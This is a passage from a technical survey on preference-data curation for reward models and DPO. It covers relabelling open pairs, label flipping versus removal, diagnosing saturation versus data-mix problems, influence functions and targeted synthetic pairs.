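Most of the advantage over the RLHFlow mix came from choosing different datasets. Filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, though it did so while removing almost four fifths of the pairs.

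About 5,000 of the Magpie prompts overlapped with RewardBench. After the team removed them, the scores rose slightly, to 93.1 and 94.3, so the overlap had probably not inflated the earlier scores. Further filtering, down to 66,000 pairs, raised the scores to 94.9 and 96.3. Liu and colleagues did not release the resulting models, partly because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

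### Relabelling 40 million open pairs

A year later, the same group had stronger reasons to distrust RewardBench, where the top scores were nearing the maximum. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. The group also trained one reward model on each of 39 popular open datasets and one on all of them combined. The best single dataset, a mix made for OLMo 2 1B, averaged 69.4 over seven benchmarks, while pairs built from Reddit answers averaged only 64.7. The combined datasets averaged 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset. On its own, this result would suggest that open data could yield no further gains.

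Liu and colleagues instead gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 open sources and checked the labels. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by models. The team removed duplicates and pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, then worked in two stages.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, including all those with original human labels, and began with the 80,000-pair set from 2024. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Annotators used these notes, search engines and other models to label some of the pairs, but made the final decision themselves. The team called these human labels gold and the labels assigned by language models silver. It then repeated the following loop eight times:

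1. Train a reward model on the silver labels, and keep the version that best predicts the gold ones.
2. Find the gold pairs that this reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, and fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A wrongly ranked pair brings in up to eight new ones, while a pair ranked correctly with 60% confidence brings in up to four.
3. Look up gold pairs similar to each fetched pair, and show them as examples to a group of language models. Each model judges the new pair several times, and the team combines the verdicts within each model and then across models. The results join the silver labels, and new human labels join the gold ones.

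The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Language models reannotated a pair only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with its label. As before, they had gold examples in their prompts. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold labels only. A further filter kept pairs whose original label agreed with this gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model. The whole process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

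### How much better labels were worth

An early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, shows what the checking achieved. The table gives average benchmark scores during the first stage. Each reward model was trained on all the pairs gathered up to that round.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Only pairs that passed the check | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
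| The same, plus failed pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Only pairs that passed a check by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus failed pairs with labels flipped | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

With the original labels, eight rounds of new pairs added 2.2 points. In the second stage, another 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the initial seed model. Curated pairs kept raising the score, and the largest gains came in the second stage.

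After round eight, the original labels gave 72.2, while the full procedure with flipped labels gave 83.0. Flipping returns most of the failed pairs to the training set, so the two sets contain mostly the same prompts and responses. Most of the 10.8-point difference should therefore come from the labels. Random errors would hardly explain such a large difference, so many of the original labels probably shared a bias.

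The final reward models show a similar gain. All the models in this table trained on the same 26 million pairs, except where noted.

| Base model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with flipped pairs added | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the decontaminated 2024 set | 69.1 |

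On Llama 3.1 8B, moving from the 2024 set to the 26 million curated pairs raised the average by 16.7 points. Adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised it another 2.8. Even the model built on Qwen3 1.7B beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Larger base models did better within each family, but the choice of family also mattered a lot, with Llama 3.1 8B beating Qwen3 8B by 6.5 points on identical data. Liu and colleagues did not also train each base model on uncurated pairs, so the table cannot show whether stronger base models gain more from cleaning.

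Policies trained with the improved reward model also scored higher. Liu and colleagues trained two models with reinforcement learning after SFT, using different reward models, and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B started at 33.2, fell to 31.6 with the older Skywork reward model of about the same size, and rose to 40.9 with the new one. Qwen2.5 7B started at 40.0 and rose to 45.9 with the older reward model and 52.3 with the new one. The prompts came from the team's own pool of hard examples, so other prompts might give smaller differences.

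### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a single round of the first stage, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples gave a result 0.9 points better than plain model annotation.

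The human annotators also needed a lot of help. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points from a starting value of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points with the notes written by language models and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and other models. Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and these sets gave scores within 0.6 points of each other before annotation, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that.

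A comparison with the gold labels supports the same conclusion. On pairs with an objective answer, language models alone agreed with the gold label 75% of the time, people without model assistance 81%, and the full combination 93%. The gold labels came from people working with such tools, which favours the combination, but the ranking is plausible because most annotators cannot check a proof or a program by reading it, and the models of the time had strong biases.

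Fewer than 20 annotators did the work over about nine months. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, so the total was between about $8,000 and $80,000, excluding computing and the unpaid time of the authors who helped with the labelling. A smaller project could still do well, because a model trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

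These experiments have several limits. The figures of 0.1 and 2.3 come from one round, and the comparison between curated and original labels comes from the early version of the dataset. The check by models alone did not cover the second stage, where human-guided curation gained most. Liu and colleagues did not examine the flipped pairs closely. Models had labelled most of the benchmark pairs, and the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. The method may therefore suit the benchmarks better than it suits people with unusual tastes.

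The weak result for language models alone is probably out of date. Late in the project, Liu and colleagues combined all their judges, including newer ones with web search, and tested them on the seven benchmarks. The combined judges averaged 86.0, slightly more than the reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the 26 million pairs. Models available in late 2026 are much stronger than those judges and may be able to do much of the checking that required people in 2025.

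### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Flipping labels worked well for Skywork-Reward-V2, but it usually fails with simpler methods. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 automatic cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO, and scored the results with a separate reward model.

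The five methods that flip suspicious labels raised the average reward in only 3 of 20 cases across the four datasets, while the eight that remove pairs raised it in 19 of 32. The best method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. It improved the average reward on all four datasets, from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF and from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only from 4.1 to 4.3 on UltraFeedback and from 6.5 to 6.8 on HelpSteer2. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead lowered the reward on every dataset except HH-RLHF, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it fell to 3.2.

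The accuracy of the check explains much of the difference. If a fraction q of the flips are correct, the new labels have an error rate of 1 − q. By the earlier rule for random errors, each flipped pair is worth (2q − 1)² of a correctly labelled one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people agreed with 60% of the flips chosen by two older reward models, and with 92% of those chosen by the two reward models from the team's own first stage. A hundred flipped pairs are worth about 4 clean ones at 60%, and about 71 at 92%. The remaining errors also follow the biases of the models that chose the flips, so they can do more harm than random ones. This fits the table of rounds, where flipping added 4.0 points after the human-guided check and only 0.3 after the check by models alone.

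A wrong flip also does more damage in Yeh and Li's experiments than in reward model training, because their experiments include an SFT stage that trains the policy to imitate the worse response.

There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about Yeh and Li's numbers. The reward models that vote on the labels may share preferences with the one that scores the results. Also, on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward almost in half, from 6.3 to 3.3. This drop is hard to explain, because removing the larger set that a majority rejected gave the best result.

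### A smaller and better mix for DPO

Djuhera and colleagues cleaned their dataset and also paid attention to what it covered. Their five sources were the Tülu 3 mix, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a general mix called ORPO, and a set of code pairs. A language model rated the difficulty and quality of each prompt, and a reward model scored both responses. The researchers kept pairs if the prompt was good and not trivially easy and the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. Within each source, they then dropped the pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses and removed duplicates.

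This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in the Tülu mix. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's average score was only 0.2 points higher than with the Tülu mix, and it scored lower on some tests, by about one point on following exact instructions (IFEval), 1.4 on competition mathematics (MATH) and 1.6 on coding (HumanEval). The filters had removed many information-seeking and reasoning prompts, whose combined share was about 33 percentage points lower than in the Tülu mix.

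Strict filtering had removed useful pairs along with the bad ones, so Djuhera and colleagues then added back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality. The final mix of 190,000 pairs, called UltraMix, beat the Tülu mix on all three of those tests. About 81% of its pairs come from the Tülu mix, so most of the improvement came from using existing pairs more selectively.

UltraMix beat the Tülu mix on all eight base models that Djuhera and colleagues tested, each after SFT. Its advantage was 1.8 to 2.5 points for the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 1.1 to 1.3 points for the four with 1 to 3 billion. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest score before DPO and gained the most. The models come from different families and the differences are small, but the results don't suggest that careful selection matters less for stronger base models.

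### Whether open data is used up

If adding open pairs with their original labels doesn't improve a model, that is weak evidence that the pairs can't improve it. For reward models, the early version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is close to a direct counterexample. Extra pairs hardly helped until their labels were corrected, and then they helped a lot.

However, part of the gain came from around 100,000 human labels and a much larger number of model judgments that the team added to old prompts and responses. A team that only filters the existing labels with public reward models should expect less, perhaps the one or two points that UltraMix gained over the Tülu mix. Cleaning also doesn't improve the responses themselves. This matters more for a policy that already writes better responses than for a reward model, which only has to rank them.

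Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment with a base model close to the strongest of late 2026. Such a model could find many of the wrong labels by itself, which would make cleaning easier. It would also already have learned much of what the correct labels could add, so the gain from cleaning might be smaller than for Llama 3.1 8B.

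## How to tell saturation from a data-mix problem

When adding more open pairs stops helping, a team can test for a data-mix problem by changing the pairs while keeping their number fixed. If the score rises, the data mix was at fault. If no change of sources, proportions or labels helps, saturation becomes more likely, though the training recipe, the base model or the test may also be limiting the score. The seven steps below cover these possibilities.

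Most of the steps compare training runs, so the training recipe needs as much care as the data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same Tülu 3 pairs from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, changing the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data). The models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. A second epoch raised the average by about three points at the two lower learning rates and lowered it by almost three at the highest. A third epoch lowered it in all five configurations tested. Two epochs are still worth testing because eight of their 18 best models used two, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

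Malik and colleagues twice list two reward models with identical settings, and each time the scores differ by about a point. A team should therefore train with several random seeds and try the same learning rates on every dataset, since a dataset that gets more attempts will tend to look better. Doubling the number of preference pairs doubles the number of training steps, so the team should also train on the smaller set for twice as many epochs. If that run matches the one on the larger set, the extra steps explain the gain.

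### 1. Check that the test can show the gain

The formula from Bai and colleagues predicts that doubling the data raises accuracy by about one point. To detect a gain that small, the test needs starting accuracy far enough below the maximum and enough prompts to distinguish the gain from chance. Wrong test labels shrink the measured gain.

The first RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, is a poor test for comparing strong reward models because gains above about 80 do not reliably carry over to other tests. A reward model from Liu and colleagues with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2, while an older model with 27 billion scored 95.0, but the small model averaged 68.6 on six newer benchmarks and the large one averaged 67.0. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so high scores there may partly reflect one way of building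 models that suits the test.

*RewardBench 2* leaves more room for improvement, but not on every skill. Five of its six skills use a best-of-four format, where random guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the paper's top-ranked reward model, which Liu and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Skill | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoid responses with factual errors | 84.6 |
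| Precise instruction following | 160 | find the response that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | prefer the right choice between complying and refusing | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | prefer the response that answers the actual question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | rank all correct answers above all wrong ones, without strong favourites among the correct ones | 81.2 |

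A reward model at this level can gain at most 1.6 points on focus, so a plateau there means little. Instruction following has the most room but only 160 prompts. For accuracy p on n prompts, the standard error is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.45 and n = 160, the standard error is 3.9 points. A one-point gain is between one and two prompts, which is too small to detect in a single run. If the team treats the prompts for two models as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points.

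Averaging across skills reduces noise less than the total of 1,865 prompts suggests, because each skill counts equally regardless of how many prompts it has. For a good 8-billion-parameter reward model, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points. The three smallest skills have less than a quarter of the prompts but account for more than 85% of the variance of the average.

A paired comparison measures the gain more precisely with the same prompts. Both models answer all n prompts, and the team counts the prompts that only the new model gets right (b) and those that only the old one gets right (c). The gain is (b − c)/n. When b and c are similar, its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

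Suppose the two models differ on 16 of the 160 prompts. Pairing the results by prompt reduces the standard error from 5.6 points to 2.5, because the other 144 prompts no longer add noise. A one-point gain is still too small to detect. At least 13 of the 16 would have to favour the new model to pass the usual 5% significance test, which means a gain of about six points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 4,000 prompts with pairing and nearly 20,000 without.

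Adding more prompts doesn't reduce variation between training runs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B with five seeds. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds. With that much variation, comparing two datasets takes about four seeds per dataset to get a standard error of half a point on the difference in accuracy. Using the same seeds for both datasets hardly helped in their experiments.

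The test also has to fit the purpose of the data. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with nine reward models that suited their policy. The reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on *RewardBench 2*, but the nine resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on a separate set of benchmarks, up from 54.1. A team that looked only at the policies would have seen a plateau and missed the spread of almost 19 points among the reward models.

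### 2. Plot score against data size for each skill

The next step is to train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data, and plot performance on each skill separately against data size on a logarithmic scale. Each smaller set should be a random subset of the next larger one. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset run a shorter version of this test and report how much training on the full set improves results over training on 10% to 25% of it.

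If the score rises steadily with each doubling of the data, returns are shrinking but have not stopped. If it rises and then levels off well below the test's maximum, that fits saturation, although wrong labels or a poor learning rate can produce the same curve. If the curve is flat from the smallest set onwards, the base model may already have the skill, or the dataset may barely cover it. *WorldPM*'s results, split by skill, show that one dataset can produce several of these shapes at once.

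An average can hide such differences. The following table gives invented results for a team that has a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, adds another 100,000 pairs of general chat, and tests both versions on 500 prompts per skill.

| Skill (invented numbers) | 100,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs | Only new model right | Only old model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 86% | 45 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 55% | 49% | 20 | 50 |
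| Mathematics | 62% | 62% | 25 | 25 |
| Safety | 83% | 83% | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 70% | 70% | | |

Chat has risen by six points and instruction following has fallen by six, both by more than three standard errors. These changes cancel out in the average, which has not moved and has a paired standard error of only 0.7 points, so a team that looked only at the average might confidently report saturation.

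Suppose 20,000 of the original pairs concerned instruction following. Their share fell from 20% to 10% when the team added the chat pairs, which may explain the loss. To test this, the team can use each instruction-following pair twice and drop 20,000 chat pairs, keeping the total at 200,000. If the instruction-following score returns to about 55%, the proportions were wrong. If it stays near 49%, the chat pairs probably reward the wrong thing, perhaps because judges chose long answers that broke a word limit.

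Malik and colleagues report a similar real case. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the base model, the Tülu 3 mix gave an average of 63.7 and the Skywork set of about 80,000 pairs gave 64.5. The averages were close, but the Skywork data was 8.5 points worse on factuality and 7.4 points better on focus. Training on both sets gave 73.3. Each figure is the best of several runs, which inflates all of them, but the gain from combining the sets is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

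If each of six skills has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. Anyone who sees a surprising change in one skill should therefore repeat the comparison with a second set of seeds before rebuilding the dataset. For a policy, someone should also read a sample of responses, because benchmark averages can miss warning signs such as sentences that end too early.

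### 3. Swap sources at equal size

The third step replaces one source with another while keeping the number of pairs fixed. The number of different prompts should ideally match too, because a source with many pairs per prompt contains less information than its size suggests.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report enough results in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* to compare the effect of a dataset's source with the effect of its size. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that averaged 56.8 across six skill groups. For each of three large datasets, they trained once on the full set and once on a sample of 60,908 pairs, the size of their UltraFeedback set.

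| Source | Pairs in the full set | Average, full set | Average, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Replacing StackExchange with UltraFeedback at equal size raised the average by 4.3 points, while using eight times as much StackExchange data raised it by only 1.1. The base model could still learn from preference pairs, so the small gain from more StackExchange data was mostly due to the source.

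That 1.1-point gain was also uneven. Compared with the smaller sample, the full StackExchange set improved truthfulness by 11.2 points but lowered coding by 2.8. These models are old and the table does not show variation between seeds, so the small differences deserve little weight.

Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF (labelled SafeRLHF in their paper) beat one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on RewardBench. At every size, PKU-SafeRLHF was the best of their four datasets on safety, but HH-RLHF was the best on reasoning. A team that needed reasoning and looked only at the overall comparison would have rejected the more useful dataset.

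If swapping one data source for another improves a skill, the original mix lacked something that the new source has. If several very different sources all give the same result, the limit probably comes from something other than the data, most likely the learning rate, the base model or the test.

### 4. Leave out one source at a time

Swapping shows how well a source works alone, while leaving a source out shows what it adds to the rest. With six sources, the leave-one-out test takes one run on the full mix and six more that each omit one source, all repeated with several seeds. The team should also do a second set of runs that replaces the omitted pairs with random pairs from the remaining sources. Otherwise, a lower score might come only from having fewer pairs.

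If removing a source lowers a skill, that source contributes something the others do not, and if removing it raises the skill, the source was doing harm. Votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) are a likely candidate for a harmful source. When Ivison and colleagues trained on the 2024 votes alone, instruction following rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but safety fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

The result is harder to interpret when removing a source changes nothing. The source may be useless, or another source may cover the same skill. If two sources overlap this way, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both would do serious damage. Teams should therefore test removing apparently useless sources together before deleting several of them.

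These runs show which sources matter, but not how much of each to use. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, set the proportions for DPO automatically. They start with a separate dataset for each task, such as coding or harmlessness, and then proceed as follows:

1. Train one specialist model on each dataset, and record its loss on every pair in that dataset.
2. Start training a generalist model, with an equal chance of drawing pairs from each dataset.
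3. For each pair drawn, compute the excess loss, which is the generalist's loss minus the specialist's, or zero if the result is negative.
4. Update the generalist to lower the average excess loss.
5. Increase the chance of drawing from datasets with a large excess loss. Keep a small minimum chance for every dataset, and return to step 3.

Suppose the generalist has a loss of 0.50 on a coding pair and the coding specialist has 0.30. The excess is 0.20, so training draws more coding pairs. If both models have a loss of 0.40 on a chat pair, the excess is zero and the pair has no effect on the update. Corrado and colleagues report average results up to 9.42% better than ordinary DPO with uniform mixing.

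The specialists also help with diagnosis. If the coding specialist does much better than the generalist on a coding test, the coding data can teach the skill but the mix prevents it. If both do equally badly, a larger share of the same data is unlikely to help. The comparison has to use test scores, because a specialist can reach a low loss by memorizing its training pairs. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns weights for preference data, in its case for training reward models.

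Other methods fit the proportions from many small runs, though they were designed for pretraining. *FastMix* (2026) describes RegMix, which trains hundreds of small models on different mixes, fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions, and uses it to choose a mix. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute by training one model per source and averaging their parameters to imitate a model trained on a mix. It then trains a predictor on the benchmark rankings of many such averages, uses it to score many new proportions, and averages the best candidates to get the final mix.

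It is unclear how well this shortcut would work for preference data. In Corrado and colleagues' experiments, averaging the specialists' parameters often gave poor results on at least one task. An averaged model might still rank the possible mixes correctly, but a team should confirm the chosen proportions with a full training run.

### 5. Relabel a sample of pairs the model gets wrong

A reward model may have memorized its training labels, so it should score only pairs it has not seen. One way to ensure this is to train on half the data, score the other half, and then switch the halves. The team takes perhaps 100 pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label, adds 100 random pairs for comparison, and has reliable judges label them all without seeing the original labels.

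If the judges mostly agree with the model, many of the original labels are wrong. If they agree with the labels, the model still has something to learn, and more pairs of that kind may help. If the judges disagree with each other, the pairs may reflect differences in taste or require more expertise than the judges have.

Looking only at the model's mistakes misses labels with a bias that the model has learned, such as a preference for longer answers. Influence functions offer a way around this. They estimate how much each training pair raises or lowers the loss on a chosen set of test pairs. The version from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, works as follows:

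1. Train a reward model on the dataset.
2. Collect validation pairs that isolate the suspected problem. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each training pair. Compress it from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, so that it fits in storage.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the validation pairs, and combine the two:

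   influence = −(validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (training-pair gradient)

5. Sort the training pairs by influence, and have people check those with the highest values.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, and Min and colleagues approximate its inverse. Without H, the formula would just compare the directions of the two gradients. If the gradients point in opposite directions, a training step on the pair makes the model worse on the validation set, and the influence is positive.

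Min and colleagues applied this to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. People judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. In a separate test, the researchers flipped some labels to favour longer answers. A biased pair then had a higher influence than a clean one about 80% of the time. With other scoring methods, including ones based on the reward model's uncertainty, the biased pair scored higher about 60% of the time.

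As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With validation pairs from HelpSteer2, the figure fell from 80% to 62%. The team also has to suspect a particular bias before it can collect the right validation pairs. People judged 38 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be correctly labeled, so automatically deleting or flipping all 100 would be a mistake.

Wang and colleagues went further in September 2026 and used a related measure to reweight every pair. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and checked whether the loss on each training pair rose and fell with the loss on parts of RM-Bench. They used the results to calculate weights meant to make the model rely less on length and formatting, then retrained it on the same 74,508 pairs.

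Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it pointed to the right one. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so the average again hid large changes, this time without any new data.

The weights also helped explain a side effect, a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on the easy version of a test for answering harmless but sensitive questions. Among training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, Wang and colleagues found 2,112 with unusually low weights. When they restored these pairs to their normal weight and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points. This is much stronger evidence than a high influence score alone, because the retraining tested the suspected cause.

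The method takes a lot of compute, with the measurements alone using about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The weights worked almost as well on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and slightly better on the 2-billion one, but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points, so the reward model did not clearly improve overall.

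### 6. Add a small targeted set for the weakest skill

Once the team knows which skill is weakest and has some idea why, it can replace a few thousand pairs in the mix with pairs made for that skill. A control run replaces the same number with new general pairs. If only the targeted pairs help, the original mix lacked the right data for that skill.

The replacement pairs should differ in the skill and as little as possible in anything else. For reward models that overvalue padding, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes padding an answer with redundant phrases and adding a pair in which the padded version is rejected.

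The team should test the skill in two different formats. If the model improves only on the test whose format resembles the new pairs, it may have learned the format rather than the skill. The tests also need enough prompts, because the 160 in *RewardBench 2* would reveal only a large effect. The team should keep measuring other skills too, since the new pairs may help one skill at the expense of another.

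Failure is less informative than success because it has several possible causes. The new pairs may be poor, there may be too few of them, or the base model may lack the necessary knowledge. If pairs with reliably correct labels, such as those in mathematics or code, also fail, bad labels are an unlikely explanation.

### 7. Repeat with another base model

The last step is to repeat the most informative comparison on a second base model, with its own learning-rate search. If the same data source fails on both models, the data is more likely to be the cause. If it fails on only one, the cause may be what that model already knows or how the team trained it.

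Ivison and colleagues trained reward models from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 2, first on UltraFeedback alone and then on a larger mix. With the larger mix, the 13B model's RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, while the 70B model's rose only from 73.6 to 73.9. Readers could easily mistake this difference for clear evidence that a stronger base model has less to gain from open data.

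The 70B model levelled off almost six points below the score the 13B model reached with the same mix. Higher scores were therefore possible on this test, and the data could improve a weaker model further. The larger model's training recipe or chance variation could explain the result, and ruling them out would require more seeds and learning rates. In best-of-N sampling, the larger mix improved results by 1.4 points with the 13B reward model and lowered them by 0.5 with the 70B one, so the larger model did not benefit in either test.

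The results from Malik and colleagues also suggest that model families differ. Adding the Tülu 3 mix to the Skywork data raised the best average by 2.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 8.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. For reward models built on three stages of Tülu 3 8B, the gains were 1.5, 2.7 and 3.5 points. On mathematics, the best Qwen reward models scored 71.6, higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 69.9, and adding the Tülu pairs to the Skywork data did not change that score. Testing a second base model from another family can therefore be more informative than testing a larger one from the same family.

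### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The average is flat and the standard error is larger than the expected gain | The test is too small | Add prompts and seeds, and compare the models prompt by prompt |
| All scores are close to the maximum | The test has no room left | Use a harder test of the same skills |
| One skill rises while another falls | Wrong proportions or conflicting labels | Restore the weaker skill's share, then relabel some of the new pairs |
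| More of one source does nothing, but another source of equal size helps | A data-mix problem | Combine the sources and leave out one at a time |
| A score rises when one source is missing | Bad labels or a misleading style in that source | Relabel a sample and check which pairs have the most harmful influence |
| Judges agree with the model against the labels | Wrong labels | Correct more labels and retrain |
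| Targeted pairs help, but the same number of general pairs do not | Missing material for that skill | Try a larger targeted set and watch the other skills |
| Only one base model levels off | Earlier training or a poor recipe for that model | Search learning rates again, then try targeted pairs |
| The reward model improves but the policy does not | A problem in reinforcement learning, or a reward model that does not suit the policy | Try best-of-N sampling, then a reward model from the policy's own family |
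| No change of source, proportions or labels helps, although the test has room | Saturation, or a limit of the base model | Try harder prompts or another training method |

The last pattern remains ambiguous after the seven steps because a team can't try every possible dataset. If another training method succeeds, the model could still learn the skill, which supports saturation. If everything fails, the base model may be too weak.

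A plateau in only the stronger of two base models is also hard to interpret. The stronger model may already have the behavior the pairs train, or its learning rate may be wrong, and both produce the same curve. Disagreement among judges is similarly ambiguous because it can come from taste or from a lack of expertise. Specialists can settle some of these disagreements, but questions of taste may have no single right label.

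## How targeted synthetic preference data is made and how well it works

A team that knows which skill its model lacks can use other models to generate preference pairs for that skill. In published comparisons, training on these pairs often works better than training on a larger number of general ones. But most of these comparisons also change which model writes the responses and how the responses are labeled, so the gain may not come from the targeting.

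### From a weak skill to a set of pairs

Suppose a policy writes well but often breaks exact formatting rules. A typical prompt asks it to explain how vaccines work in exactly four numbered steps, without any commas. A short program can check both rules, so the whole process is easy to follow:

1. Measure the weakness. The team tests the policy on 1,000 prompts with rules of this kind, and 60% of its answers obey all of them. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so a gain of five points would stand out.
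2. Write the prompts. A model adds rules to ordinary requests on many subjects. The team keeps some types of rule, such as word limits, out of the training data, to test later whether the skill carries over to them.
3. Generate two responses that differ in the wanted respect. As with the goldfish poems, the rejected response can come from a request that leaves out one rule, such as the ban on commas.
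4. Verify the label. The program confirms that the chosen response obeys every rule and that the rejected one breaks at least one. A judge model confirms that the chosen response is still a good explanation, because four meaningless lines would also satisfy the program.
5. Filter. The team removes duplicates and prompts that overlap with the test, and balances features such as length between chosen and rejected responses.
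6. Mix. The new pairs replace perhaps a tenth of the general pairs, so the total stays the same.
7. Retest. The team measures the trained rules, the held-out rules and every other skill it cares about.

For the third step, the team can also sample several responses from the policy and use the program to sort them. If the policy follows the rules 60% of the time, four samples include both a success and a failure for 84% of prompts. At 95%, that falls to 19%. The same prompts yield fewer usable pairs as the policy improves, so the team has to make the rules harder.

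In 2024, the Tülu 3 team made nearly 20,000 preference pairs by loosening one constraint in each prompt. Adding them to a general mix raised both the IFEval score and the average score. The team also made sets for mathematics and code, but neither improved its target skill, and both slightly lowered the average.

Another experiment suggests why the program should check both responses. The team generated over 66,000 more pairs with added rules and kept about 26,000 whose chosen response obeyed them. Training on these pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point. The team didn't check the rejected responses, so in some pairs both responses may have obeyed the rules and differed only in other ways.

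### Starting from a written criterion

For most skills, no program can check the answer, so *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses model judges. The method, CAPS, starts with a written criterion such as "cite primary sources". A model writes prompts where the criterion might matter, and a pool of models writes 20 responses to each. A judge then gives every response two scores from 1 to 10. Score A measures how well the response meets the criterion. Score B measures overall quality, and the judge assigns it without seeing the criterion.

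One filter tests whether the criterion matters for a given prompt. It compares responses with an A score above 7 to those below 7:

d = (average B of the high group − average B of the low group) / spread of B within the groups

CAPS keeps the prompt if d is between 0.5 and 2. Citing legal sources does little for a poem, so d would be near zero. A very large d often means the difference is trivial, such as an answer in the wrong language.

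A second filter looks at individual pairs. With ΔA and ΔB for the differences between the two responses' scores, it computes

attribution ratio = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB)

CAPS keeps only pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6 and ranks them by the ratio times ΔB. This product equals the smaller of ΔA and ΔB, so the top-ranked pairs differ clearly both on the criterion and in overall quality.

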